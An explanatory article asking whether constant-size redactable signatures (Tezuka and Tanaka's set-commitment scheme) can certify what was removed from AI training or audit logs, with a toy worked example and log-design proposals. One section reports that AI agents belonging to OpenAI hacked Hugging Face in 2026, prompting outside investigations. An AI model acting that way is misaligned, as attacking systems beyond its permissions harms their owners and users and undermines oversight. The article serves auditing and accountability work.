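# Can constant-size redactable signatures certify what was removed from an AI training or audit log?

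## What a redactable signature is and what an auditor would want from one

A redactable signature is a digital signature that can still be verified after someone removes parts of the signed document. The person removing them does not need the signer's secret key, and the verifier does not need to see the removed parts. Cryptographers proposed the idea in the early 2000s for documents such as academic transcripts and government files, where a reader may be entitled to see only some of the contents. In most later schemes, the signature grows with the document. Tezuka and Tanaka (2022), in *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment*, built one whose signature stays the same length however many parts the document has.

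AI developers hold records that raise the same difficulty. A training log lists what data went into a model and when. An audit log lists what the model or the people running it did. An evaluation record gives the model's test results and the conditions of each test. Outside auditors want to read these records, but developers want to hold back customers' data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. No developer is known to use Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme for this purpose, so the case for it depends on the mathematics and on what auditors need.

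### How outsiders learn about redactions today

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states in one sentence that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has nearly the same sentence, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a copy of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public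 version.

In all of these cases, the public must rely on the evaluator's word. That word may be accurate, but readers cannot check it, and nothing in the published files links the remaining text to the original.

Suppose that at the end of March a developer signs a 1,000-entry log of an AI agent's work. Entry 417 contains a customer's medical history, so the developer cuts it before giving the log to an evaluator. The evaluator runs the signature check on the other 999 entries, and it fails. It would fail in the same way if the developer had deleted a single comma or rewritten half the log.

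### Hashes, signatures and commitments

This is because an ordinary signature relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

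A digital signature scheme uses a secret signing key sk and a public key pk. The signer computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m) on a message m. Anyone can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Signing software usually hashes the message and signs the hash, so removing even one comma from the message makes verification fail.

In the standard security test for a signature scheme, an attacker gets signatures on any messages they choose and then tries to produce a valid signature on a different message. The scheme passes if every efficient attacker's chance of success is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the security parameter (roughly, the key length). Under this test, a log without entry 417 is a new message, so an ordinary signature scheme would count as broken if its signature on the full log were still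 valid after the deletion.

The auditor needs proof that the 999 entries belonged to the record as it stood in March. A new signature on the shortened log would not provide it. Tezuka and Tanaka give other reasons not to rely on signing again, which are that the original signer may be out of reach or that signing may take too much computation. *Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) adds that the signer's key may have expired and that the original signature may carry a secure timestamp. Only the timestamp matters much for an AI developer, which controls the signing key and can sign again in a fraction of a second. Even if an outsider holds a dated copy of the March signature, nothing links it to a log that the developer signs in June, and the developer could have rewritten every line in the meantime.

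Commitments make that kind of proof possible. A commitment scheme works like a sealed envelope. From a message m, the committer computes a short value C, which can be made public, and opening information O, which stays private until the committer wants to reveal m. The scheme is binding if the committer cannot later open C to a different message, and hiding if C alone reveals nothing about m. A common method is to pick a long random string r and publish C = H(r ‖ m), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Without r, anyone who knew that an entry read either "passed" or "failed" could hash both words and see which one matched. Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme signs a set commitment, which fixes a whole set of entries in one short value and allows a later proof that particular entries belong to the set.

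### The simplest redactable signature

It is possible to build a redactable signature with no commitment at all. Kissel, in *Policy-Based Redactable Signatures*, describes the most basic version. The signer splits the document into n blocks, picks one random string r for the whole document, and signs each block separately:

σᵢ = Sign(sk, r ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

To remove entry 417, the redactor deletes m₄₁₇ and σ₄₁₇, and the other 999 signatures still verify. The index i fixes each entry's place, so a reader who finds 416 followed by 418 knows that entry 417 is missing. The string r stops anyone from combining genuine entries from two months into a false log.

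The scheme needs one signature per entry, which is a burden for a log with millions of entries. It also doesn't record how many entries the log had, so a redactor can remove the last ten without leaving a gap that an auditor would notice.

In any redactable signature scheme, a signer signs the full record, a redactor removes parts of it, and a verifier checks what is left. Tezuka and Tanaka's formal definitions for documents made of sets include one guarantee for the verifier and one for the redactor.

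Unforgeability protects the verifier. Even if an attacker without the signing key can collect signatures on any sets of entries, they cannot produce a valid signature on another set unless it is a subset of a set the signer signed.

Privacy protects the redactor by hiding what was removed. In the formal definition, an attacker chooses two sets, M₀ and M₁, and a smaller set M′ contained in both. The challenger flips a coin to choose M₀ or M₁, signs that set, and redacts it to M′. The attacker receives the result and has to guess which set was signed. The scheme is private if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half.

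The definition of unforgeability assumes that the attacker lacks the signing key. An AI developer that publishes a redacted log will usually be both the signer and the redactor, so unforgeability alone protects the auditor against forgery by others but not by the developer.

### Removing and rewriting

*Content extraction signatures*, by Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng (2001), described one of the first designs, in which Alice signs a document that Bob owns. Bob extracts some portions together with a signature on them, and a third party, Cathy, can verify that those portions came from Alice without learning anything about the rest. Alice has no stake in what Bob leaves out, so her signature is worth more to Cathy than a developer's signature on its own log is to an auditor.

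A second line of work began with talks by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, who proposed signatures that permit kinds of "forgeries" the signer has chosen in advance. Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner developed the proposal into a formal theory of homomorphic signatures in 2002. These signatures let anyone with the public key transform a signed message in a permitted way and compute a valid signature on the result. Deletion was one of the permitted transformations, and their redactable scheme replaces every deleted position with the same special symbol. Ateniese and colleagues explain that these marks are necessary to prevent attacks on meaning. Without a mark, for example, someone could delete "not" from "the model did not pass the test" and leave a false sentence made entirely of authentic words.

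Ateniese and colleagues themselves proposed something that resembles redaction and gives an auditor much less. In a sanitizable signature the signer designates certain blocks as changeable and names a censor, who holds a separate secret key. The censor can put any text into those blocks and produce a valid signature on the new version. If the result of a safety test sat in a changeable block, the censor could turn "failed" into "passed". The signer can prove to a court that the censor made a change, but that is little comfort where the signer and the censor work for the same company. (Early papers on redactable signatures also use the word "sanitizing", and Tezuka and Tanaka warn that they mean removal by it.)

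Rewriting has legitimate uses for which deletion works poorly. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of medical records for a cancer study, which may need the time between treatments but not the dates. A redactable scheme can approximate this if the signer signs the exact date and the interval as separate entries in advance, so that the redactor can remove the date and leave the interval. The auditor then has to trust that the interval matched the date when the developer signed them.

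### Five claims an auditor may want certified

An auditor could take "the signature on this redacted log is valid" to mean any of five assurances, each of which requires different evidence.

1. *The remaining text is authentic.* Every entry in the release stood in the signed log, character for character. This is what unforgeability delivers, subject to the caveat about who holds the key.

2. *The release shows how many entries are missing and where they stood.* An auditor who knows that three entries are gone between a failed test and the decision to release a model knows what to ask about. Much of the cryptographic literature has worked towards the opposite. Derler, Pöhls and colleagues (2015), in *A General Framework for Redactable Signatures and New Constructions*, treat transparency as an important property, and by it they mean that an outsider cannot tell a redacted document from one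 that the signer signed in that form. Their three schemes conceal the length of the original, the positions of the removals and the fact that anyone removed anything. That suits a patient's file, and it would defeat an audit. A scheme without transparency is not automatically good enough either, since a reader may be able to tell that a document has been cut without being able to tell by how much.

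3. *The release describes truthfully what kind of material is missing.* The developer might leave the label "customer data" where entry 417 used to be. If the label was part of the signed log, the signature shows that the developer did not invent it for this release. Whether the label was accurate when someone first wrote it is a question about that person's honesty.

4. *The log was complete.* Everything that should have gone into the log did. If an agent's action never reached the log, nobody has to delete it afterwards, and the signature has nothing to detect. Evidence on this point has to come from elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives a list of what the evaluators want from developers: complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and try to reproduce the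 behaviour.

5. *The removals were justified.* Entry 417 really does hold medical data, and that is a good enough reason to withhold it. As Kissel notes, known schemes generally let a third party remove whatever it likes, so a valid signature says nothing about permission. Kissel's own constructions let the signer attach a policy P at signing time, and a redaction from m to m′ then goes through only if P(m′) = 1. Where the developer is the signer, the developer also writes the policy.

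An auditor can have some of these without the others. A developer that never recorded its failed tests could still publish a log in which every word is authentic and every gap is numbered and labelled. In METR's statements, by contrast, people who had access beyond the published text judge whether the withheld material mattered, which no signature can do. A signature works well for checking the surviving text against an earlier record, which METR's statements don't let readers do. A redactable signature would therefore supplement an evaluator's access but could not replace it.

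### Removing an entry does not change the model

"Removed from the training log" could also be read to mean that the data no longer affects the model, which none of the five claims covers. During training, each batch of data changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting a log entry later does not reverse those changes. If a developer deletes the entry recording that a set of medical transcripts was used in training, then issues a valid signature on the rest of the log, the model has still learned from the transcripts.

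Removing the influence of data from a trained model is a separate problem from redacting a log. Researchers call it machine unlearning, and the most direct solution is to retrain the model without the data. In The Decoder's account, the investigators' requests include ablation tests, in which the developer removes specific parts of the training data and studies how the resulting behaviour differs. These tests require new training, whereas redacting a log involves editing a text file and doing some arithmetic.

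After someone asks a developer to delete their data, the signed log may contain an entry stating that the developer retrained the model without it. A redactable signature can show that this entry belongs to the signed log, but finding out whether the retraining took place and worked requires examining the training run and testing the model.

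## How the constant-size scheme signs, redacts and verifies

Most redactable signatures grow with the record because the signer has to supply something extra for every part that a redactor might remove. In Kissel's description of the scheme for sets by Derler and colleagues, for example, the signer condenses all the entries into one short value, signs that value, and attaches a separate proof of membership for each entry. The redactor removes an entry by deleting its proof. A 1,000-entry log therefore carries 1,000 proofs in addition to the signature.

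Tezuka and Tanaka use the example of a government archive, where officials keep signed documents on a private cloud server. When a citizen requests a document, an official retrieves it, removes the private information and releases the rest. Long signatures slow down uploading, so Tezuka and Tanaka wanted a signature whose length would not depend on the number of entries, before or after redaction. They call this property compactness. It reduces only the space the signature takes up, since the documents still need storage in proportion to their length.

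Three earlier designs were also compact, but Tezuka and Tanaka objected to the assumptions in their security proofs. Ahn, Boneh and colleagues (2012) relied on the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with a perfectly random function that everyone can query. Real hash functions are public programs, so a proof of this kind does not strictly apply to them. The scheme in Sanders's *Efficient Redactable Signature and Application to Anonymous Credentials* (2019) has a proof in the generic group model, where an attacker can combine and compare the mathematical objects involved but, unlike a real attacker, cannot exploit how a computer stores them. Camenisch and colleagues published a scheme in 2015 that can do without both models, but it then needs three non-standard assumptions, one of which becomes more demanding as the signer issues more signatures. Tezuka and Tanaka's design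 avoids both models and needs two non-standard assumptions.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

The scheme hides numbers in a form that lets anyone calculate with them without being able to read them. To do this it uses a group, which is a collection of elements with a rule for adding them. One fixed element, G, is called the generator, and [x] means the sum of x copies of G. The sequence [0], [1], [2], ... repeats after p steps, where p is a prime about 255 bits long, so all arithmetic on x is modulo p.

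Computing [x] from x is quick even when x is enormous, but if someone picked x at random, nobody knows a feasible way to recover it from [x] on an ordinary computer. Anyone can add [x] and [y] to get [x + y], or multiply [x] by a known number c to get [cx]. As far as anyone knows, though, they cannot compute [xy] from [x] and [y].

A pairing partly lifts this last restriction. It uses two groups, with elements written [x]₁ and [y]₂, and a function e that combines one element from each into an element of a third group. The result depends only on the product xy, so anyone can test whether xy = zw by comparing e([x]₁, [y]₂) with e([z]₁, [w]₂), without learning any of the four numbers. The multiplication works only once because e doesn't accept elements of the third group as input.

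### Committing to a log

Tezuka and Tanaka took their set commitment from Fuchsbauer, Hanser and Slamanig's *Structure-Preserving Signatures on Equivalence Classes and Constant-Size Anonymous Credentials* (2018). The commitment was part of a system that lets people prove some facts about themselves, such as holding a driving licence, without showing the rest of their credential.

Before anyone can commit to anything, someone has to create a commitment key. They pick a random secret number a and publish its powers in hidden form:

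[a]₁, [a²]₁, …, [a^ℓ]₁ and [a]₂, [a²]₂, …, [a^ℓ]₂

Here ℓ is the largest number of entries a log may have. The number a is the trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can make false witnesses. Nobody needs it after this step, but in Tezuka and Tanaka's algorithms the signer generates the key and so could keep it.

The next step is to turn each log entry into a number between 0 and p − 1. Fuchsbauer and colleagues do this for text of any length with a collision-resistant hash function. Collision resistance is a much weaker assumption than the random oracle model. If someone found two entries with the same hash, a proof for one would also work for the other. The log is now a set of numbers S. A set has no order and no repeats, so two identical entries would count once unless each includes its line number.

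The committer then encodes S as a polynomial that is zero at exactly the entries of the log:

f_S(X) = (X − s₁)(X − s₂)…(X − sₙ)

Different sets give different polynomials, and taking an entry out of the set means dividing by one bracket. The committer picks a random non-zero number r and computes

C = [r · f_S(a)]₁

The committer can do this without knowing a. Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary polynomial with known coefficients. The committer multiplies the published [a]₁, [a²]₁ and so on by those coefficients, adds the results and multiplies the sum by r. The opening information O consists of the number r and a bit that marks the exceptional case where an entry equals a. In that case f_S(a) would be zero and C would reveal this, so Fuchsbauer and colleagues have the committer choose C at random instead and set the bit to 1. This case should never arise in practice, since finding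 such an entry would mean discovering the trapdoor, but covering it lets them prove that the commitment hides its contents perfectly.

### Signing, redacting and checking

The signer computes a commitment C to the log, then signs C to produce σ_C. The finished signature is (C, σ_C, O).

For σ_C, Tezuka and Tanaka chose the scheme in Kiltz, Pan and Wee's *Structure-Preserving Signatures from Standard Assumptions, Revisited* (2015). It signs group elements such as C directly, works with the same type of pairing as the set commitment, and has a security proof that uses neither idealised model. Tezuka and Tanaka's theorems hold for any secure signature scheme that can sign C, so a developer could instead write C out as bytes and sign it with the scheme it already uses for its software. Security would then also depend on that scheme's assumptions.

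Redaction splits S into the disclosed entries D and the removed entries R. The polynomial splits in the same way: f_S(X) = f_D(X) · f_R(X). The redactor computes the witness

W = [r · f_R(a)]₁

and puts it in place of the opening, which gives (C, σ_C, W). The commitment and its signature stay as they were, and the signing key plays no part. If the only removed entry is number 417 of a 1,000-entry log, f_R(X) is simply X − s₄₁₇. The witness then takes one subtraction and one multiplication, although the redaction algorithm first checks the original signature and opening against the whole log.

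The verifier receives the disclosed entries and the three-part signature. After checking σ_C, the verifier hashes the disclosed entries, multiplies out f_D(X), uses the commitment key to compute [f_D(a)]₂, and tests whether

e(W, [f_D(a)]₂) = e(C, [1]₂)

The hidden numbers multiply to r · f_R(a) · f_D(a) on the left and r · f_S(a) · 1 on the right. The two sides are equal when the disclosed and removed entries together make up the signed set. The verifier needs neither r nor anything from R.

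Someone who receives a redacted log cannot redact it further. Removing another entry s would require multiplying the witness by (a − s), and the recipient lacks the hidden version of r · f_R(a) · a needed to compute this. Tezuka and Tanaka therefore list their scheme as allowing redaction only once. If an evaluator receives 999 entries from a developer and wants to publish 900 of them, the developer has to make a separate witness for those 900.

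### A worked example

Here is an example with small numbers and nothing hidden. Let p = 101, so that 120 counts as 19. Let the trapdoor be a = 7 and the random number be r = 3. The log has three entries, which hash to 2, 3 and 5.

The commitment key consists of the powers of 7 modulo 101, which are 7, 49 and 40. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f_S(X) = (X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 5) = X³ − 10X² + 31X − 30

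The signer substitutes the published powers and gets 40 − 10 × 49 + 31 × 7 − 30 = −263, which is 40 modulo 101. Multiplying the factors directly gives the same result: (7 − 2)(7 − 3)(7 − 5) = 5 × 4 × 2 = 40. The commitment is C = 3 × 40 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101, and the signer signs 19.

The redactor now removes entry 3 and discloses entries 2 and 5. The removed part of the polynomial has the value 7 − 3 = 4, so the witness is W = 3 × 4 = 12. The verifier computes (7 − 2)(7 − 5) = 10 from the disclosed entries and multiplies it by 12 to get 120, which equals 19 modulo 101, so the release passes.

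In the real scheme, every value that depends on *a* is encoded in a group element. The signer computes [19]₁ without learning that it contains 19, and the verifier uses the pairing to compare the two products.

### Why an outsider cannot add or change an entry

Tezuka and Tanaka's first theorem is that their scheme is unforgeable if the signature on C is secure and the set commitment is both binding and subset-sound. Subset-soundness means that nobody can produce a witness for entries outside the committed set.

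The proof divides forgeries into three cases. If the forged signature contains a commitment that the signer never signed, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature. If the signer did sign the commitment, the attacker must have supplied either a false opening, which breaks binding, or a false witness, which breaks subset-soundness. These cases cover every forgery and the reductions are tight, so an attacker's chance of forging a redactable signature is at most the sum of the chances of breaking the ordinary signature scheme, binding and subset-soundness.

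Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove binding by showing that two different openings of one commitment would expose the trapdoor. In the toy example, the set {2, 3, 5} with r = 3 gives C = 19. The set {1, 4} with r = 74 gives 19 as well. Anyone who knew both openings could write down the equation

3(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 5) = 74(X − 1)(X − 4)

and solve it modulo 101, and one of the solutions would be X = 7. Efficient methods for solving such equations exist at full size too. So a person who could open a commitment in two ways could also extract a from the commitment key, which the ℓ-co-discrete-logarithm assumption (ℓ-co-DL) rules out.

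The argument for subset-soundness turns on the difference between polynomials and fractions. An honest witness is easy to compute because f_D(X) divides f_S(X) exactly, leaving a polynomial, and the commitment key allows anyone to evaluate a polynomial at a. Suppose instead that someone claims that the toy log contained 2 and 4. Dividing f_S(X) by (X − 2)(X − 4) leaves a remainder, and the witness would have to be

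W = [r(a − 4) − r/(a − 4)]₁

The forger can compute the first term, but the second requires dividing by a − 4, and the key contains only powers of a. (In the toy example, where a is visible, the false witness is 8, and 8 × 15 does equal 19 modulo 101.) Fuchsbauer and colleagues' second assumption, the ℓ-co-generalised-strong-Diffie-Hellman assumption (ℓ-co-GSDH), is that no efficient attacker can produce the hidden value of such a fraction. That is, given the commitment key, no efficient attacker can find polynomials g and h, with g of lower degree than h and h of degree at most ℓ, together with the group element [g(a)/h(a)]₁.

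All of this assumes that the attacker sees only the public key. In the definition of unforgeability, an honest party generates the commitment key, and the attacker never receives *a*.

### Why the removed entries stay hidden

The second theorem is that the scheme is private if the set commitment is perfectly hiding, as Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove theirs to be. Their commitment hides the set because, for any given commitment and any set that does not contain a, exactly one value of the random factor r produces that commitment from that set. In the toy example, someone who knows that C = 19 and a = 7 still cannot tell {2, 3, 5} from {1, 4}, because r is as likely to be 74 as 3.

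The witness W does not help the attacker either. Since C contains r · f_S(a) and W contains r · f_R(a), W is always the commitment C divided by f_D(a). It depends only on C, the disclosed entries and the trapdoor, which are the same whatever entries were removed. The rest of the signature, σ_C, is made from C alone. The attacker in the privacy game therefore does no better than guessing at random.

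The factor r protects even entries that are easy to guess, as the random string does in a simple hash commitment. An auditor who knew r could recompute the commitment for each likely wording of a removed entry and see which one gave C. A redactor must therefore withhold the original opening from anyone who receives a redacted version.

Privacy also lasts longer than unforgeability. A future attacker with unlimited computing power could compute the value a from the commitment key and make false witnesses for old logs, but still couldn't learn from C and W what the removed entries contained. This guarantee covers only the signature. Readers may still infer removed content from the disclosed text or by comparing several releases of the same log.

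### How much the proofs rest on

When used with the signature scheme of Kiltz and colleagues, the constant-size scheme relies only on ℓ-co-DL, ℓ-co-GSDH and the symmetric external Diffie-Hellman assumption (SXDH). SXDH is a standard assumption that holds if, in each of the two groups, nobody who sees [x] and [y] can tell [xy] from a random element.

The two assumptions with ℓ in their names become stronger as ℓ grows, because a longer commitment key gives an attacker more powers of a to work with. Tezuka and Tanaka count it as an advantage that ℓ is fixed in advance and does not rise with the number of signatures. They also claim that the scheme avoids the generic group model, which is true of their proof. But the case for one of their assumptions, ℓ-co-GSDH, still depends on that model. Fuchsbauer and colleagues, who introduced the assumption, support it by showing that it holds in the generic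 group model, with an error bound that grows with the cube of ℓ. Moving the model out of the security proof is still an improvement, because cryptographers can study a precisely stated assumption on its own and try to break it, but the improvement is smaller than the comparison with Sanders might suggest.

The scheme's proven security also weakens as a developer signs more logs, which the list of assumptions doesn't show. Jutla and Roy explain in *Improved Structure Preserving Signatures under Standard Bilinear Assumptions* that the proof for Kiltz and colleagues' scheme bounds a forger's chance of success by roughly Q² times the chance of breaking the underlying Diffie-Hellman problem, where Q is the number of signatures the forger has obtained. For a million signed logs, that factor is a trillion. Nobody has turned this loose bound into an attack, but a cautious developer would want larger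 groups to compensate. Jutla and Roy's own version reduces the factor to about Q log Q, or about 20 million for the same number of logs, and its signatures are one group element shorter. Tezuka and Tanaka's theorems still hold if it replaces the original.

### What "constant" covers

BLS12-381 is a widely used choice of pairing groups. In compressed form, an element of its first group takes 48 bytes and an element of its second takes 96. A number modulo p takes 32 bytes. The parts add up as follows.

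| Part | Original signature | Redacted signature |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment C | 48 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Signature σ_C (six elements of the first group, one of the second) | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| Opening O (a number and one bit) | 32 bytes and 1 bit | none |
| Witness W | none | 48 bytes |
| Total | 464 bytes and 1 bit | 480 bytes |

Tezuka and Tanaka's comparison table instead lists the original signature as eight elements of the first group, one of the second and one bit, which would be 480 bytes and 1 bit. A note adds that redaction makes the signature shorter. In their algorithms, however, the opening is a number, not a group element, so the original has only seven elements of the first group, and redaction makes the signature almost 16 bytes longer. Jutla and Roy count seven elements in total for Kiltz and colleagues' signature, which agrees with the algorithms. The discrepancy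 doesn't affect the claim that both lengths are constant.

The commitment key is far larger, with one element of each group for every entry that the largest permitted log may contain, or 144 bytes per entry. That comes to 144 kilobytes for logs of up to 1,000 entries and 144 megabytes for logs of up to a million. (The public key for σ_C adds a few hundred bytes. Tezuka and Tanaka count four elements for it in their table but list seven in their algorithm, not including the generator.) Large keys are common in this area. Kissel names key size as the drawback of most pairing-based accumulators, and *Redactable Signature Schemes and Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2023) examines another scheme with a constant-size signature whose public key grows in proportion to the message. But one key serves every log up to the maximum size, so an auditor has to download it only once. To check a redacted log, the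 auditor needs little more than the key's elements in the second group, and only as many of those as there are disclosed entries.

The verifier's work also grows with the number of entries received. For 999 entries, the verifier must hash them all, multiply out 999 brackets and do 999 multiplications in the second group. Multiplying out the brackets one at a time takes about half a million multiplications modulo p. For a million entries, the same method would take about half a trillion, so large logs need faster polynomial methods. Only the final pairing checks, three equations for σ_C and one for the witness, take a fixed amount of work.

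Fuchsbauer and colleagues designed the scheme to reduce the work of computing the witness, which in their application is done by a user proving something about a credential. They note that placing W in the second group would speed up verification, because the verifier could then work with the smaller elements of the first. On BLS12-381, this change would lengthen the redacted signature from 480 to 528 bytes. For an audit log that many people will check, faster verification seems worth the extra 48 bytes.

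### What the check leaves out

A valid redacted signature shows that every disclosed entry was in the signed set. It doesn't show how many other entries were in it. The toy example makes this plain. A reader who receives the entries 2 and 5 with C = 19 and W = 12 could be looking at any of these logs, among others:

| Full log | Random number r | Entries removed | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 5} | 12 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
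| {2, 3, 5} | 3 | 1 | 19 | 12 |
| {1, 2, 4, 5} | 68 | 2 | 19 | 12 |

This follows from perfect hiding. The commitment is a single random-looking element, and the witness is that element divided by a value that depends only on the disclosed entries and a. If the pair revealed how many entries were missing, it would reveal something about the removed part of the log. Because the privacy theorem rules this out, the bare scheme cannot certify the second of the five claims an auditor may want certified, that the release shows how many entries are missing and where they stood.

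The first row of the table shows that a log can have a redacted signature even if nothing was removed. Tezuka and Tanaka's redaction algorithm accepts any non-empty subset of the log, including the whole log. In that case R is empty, f_R(X) equals 1, and the witness is [r]₁. The resulting signature passes the check for redacted signatures, although it covers every entry. Tezuka and Tanaka class their scheme as lacking transparency because anyone can distinguish an original signature, which contains an opening, from a redacted one, which contains a witness. An auditor can use this difference to detect that someone ran the redaction algorithm, but not whether they removed any entries.

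The commitment key limits how many entries can be missing. Without the trapdoor, nobody can commit to more than ℓ entries, because the key stops at a^ℓ. If the key allows 1,000 entries and the release contains 999, at most one is missing. If the key allows a million, up to 999,001 could be missing from the same release. A developer that wants one key for all its logs will choose a large ℓ, so the limit will provide very little information about a typical log.

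An auditor can use the signature to verify how many entries were removed only when that number is zero. If the developer claims to have removed nothing, the auditor can ask for the original signature, with the opening r in place of a witness, and check that C = [r · f_S(a)]₁ for the entries received. Binding then guarantees that these entries are the whole committed set. A developer that had secretly removed entry 3 from the toy log would need to present 12 as the opening for {2, 5}. In the real scheme, it can compute the witness [12]₁, which is a group element, but it cannot extract the number 12 from it without knowing a. Once the developer has removed even one entry, it can no longer hand over r without letting others test guesses about that entry, and any count of missing entries has to come from the disclosed entries themselves.

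## Arranging a log so that removals can be seen

The signature in Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme doesn't reveal what is missing, so the signer has to put that information into the log before signing, in elements that stay in every release.

### Order numbers

An example adapted from Tezuka and Tanaka is the text "We mustn't go. We must wait." If each word is an element, the set has five elements: "We", "mustn't", "go.", "must" and "wait." The second "We" disappears because a set has no repeats. Someone can rearrange these words into "We must go. We mustn't wait." Both texts give the same set, so the original signature is valid for both.

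To fix this, Tezuka and Tanaka propose attaching a number to each element before signing, as in "We‖1", "mustn't‖2" and "go.‖3". The set now has six elements, and the reader can put them back in order. Tezuka and Tanaka intend the numbers only to prevent reordering, but a gap in the numbers also shows that an element is missing, as it does when a signer numbers and signs each entry separately.

The signer needs to keep the number separate from the text, for instance by always writing it with eight digits. Otherwise "score 1" with the number 12 and "score 11" with the number 2 would both become "score 112", and a redactor could pass off one as the other. The verifier should also reject repeated elements. Samelin, Pöhls and colleagues (2012), in *Redactable Signatures for Independent Removal of Structure and Content*, point out that an earlier scheme for sets was forgeable because its verification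 algorithm didn't check for copies.

### A signed total

A reader can't use the numbers to detect removals from the end. If the redactor removes elements 4, 5 and 6, the reader receives "We mustn't go." with the numbers 1 to 3 and no gap.

Hash chains have the same weakness. Each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the link from the next one. Deleting entries from the end breaks no link, because nothing follows them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions and records each decision in a numbered hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each record before saving it to disk. Over five runs, database crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still verified,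 and the numbers had no gaps. Shaw detected the losses by comparing the chains with separate records kept by the software that had requested the decisions.

The usual solution is to fix the number of entries as well as their contents. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) proposed a standard for ordinary computer logs that numbers messages so that missing ones can be detected. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) proposes storing a hash of the whole log and its entry count, so that a verifier can later tell if the log has become shorter. In Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, the signer can add a header element that gives the total number of entries.

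A total protects only against removals made after signing. If someone had counted the entries in Shaw's experiment after a crash, the total would have matched the shortened chain.

The scheme treats the header like any other element, so a redactor can also remove it, and auditors have to reject releases without one. Alternatively, the signer can prevent its removal by signing it together with the commitment C. The signature scheme of Kiltz and colleagues can sign several group elements at once, so the signer could convert the header into a group element and include it. This would add one element to the public key without making the signature longer.

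### Stubs and bodies

If the entries are numbered and the total is known, an auditor can tell that entry 3 is missing but learns nothing else about it. The signer can fix this by splitting each entry into two elements with the same number, a stub that briefly describes the entry, such as by time and type of event, and a body that holds the content. The redactor may remove bodies but must leave every stub in place.

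Samelin and colleagues had already separated structure from content in 2012. In one of their examples, a university signs a list of students and grades, sorted from best to worst. Deleting the grades leaves the ranking visible, so they designed a scheme that lets the redactor remove the order too. The signer has to sign the relation between every pair of elements, which takes about half a million signatures for 1,000 elements. They also wanted to hide that anything was missing. An audit log needs a permanent structure and removable content, which is easier to provide.

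Some recent logs for AI agents already have this split, although they use hashes rather than redactable signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one built to settle disputes about what an agent did. For each event, the log keeps a small record with a number, the time, the name of the tool the agent used, and a hash of the content. The content is stored separately and can be encrypted. An outsider can check that the record belongs to the log without seeing the content.

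### An example with six entries

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent and logs six entries. The signer turns them into thirteen elements: six stubs, six bodies and a header giving the total. The developer gives an auditor eleven of these and withholds the bodies of entries 3 and 5.

| Entry | Stub | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, test begins | Released |
| 2 | 09:04, tool call | Released |
| 3 | 09:05, tool output | Removed |
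| 4 | 09:11, test result | Released: "failed" |
| 5 | 09:20, staff decision | Removed |
| 6 | 09:31, agent shut down | Released |

If the removed bodies hash to b₃ and b₅, the witness is W = [r(a − b₃)(a − b₅)]₁. The auditor's software hashes the eleven elements and runs the signature check. It then applies some rules that are not part of Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme:

1. The release must contain exactly one header.
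2. It must contain exactly one stub for each number from 1 to the total, and no other stubs.
3. It may contain at most one body for each of these numbers, and no other bodies.

The release passes, and the software reports that the bodies of entries 3 and 5 are missing.

The auditor now knows that the signed log listed entry 3 as tool output from 09:05 and entry 5 as a staff decision from 09:20. The decision came nine minutes after a failed test, so the auditor has good reason to ask about it. The developer could try to hide that entry 5 existed by removing its stub too. With a new witness for the remaining ten elements, the signature check would succeed, but the release would break the second rule because stub 5 is missing. Removing both parts of entry 6 would leave the numbers 1 to 5 without a gap, but the header would still give the total as six.

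The auditor cannot tell what the missing bodies contain, whether their stubs describe them correctly, or whether the developer had a good reason to withhold them. The signature also doesn't prove that exactly two elements are missing. The auditor infers that number from the header and the stubs, which the developer wrote. Because the witness hides how many elements the redactor removed, the signed set could contain no body for entry 3, or two different ones. Only a dishonest signer, not an outsider, could arrange this.

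Splitting the entries roughly doubles the number of elements. For a log of 1,000 entries, the commitment key needs room for 2,001 elements, or 288 kilobytes instead of 144. The redacted signature is still 480 bytes long.

### How finely to cut an entry

If each entry has a single body, a developer who needs to hide one customer's name in a long tool output must withhold the entire output. Splitting the body into smaller pieces would let the auditor see more.

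In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, Oswal (2026) argues for dividing records by field. Oswal's system checks an AI agent's actions against a company's rules and records them in a permanent log. If a rule forbids the agent to send email outside the company, the system needs the domain of the recipient's address to apply it, but not the recipient's name or the subject line. A system that treated the email as a single unit would have to disclose all three or leave the rule unenforced.

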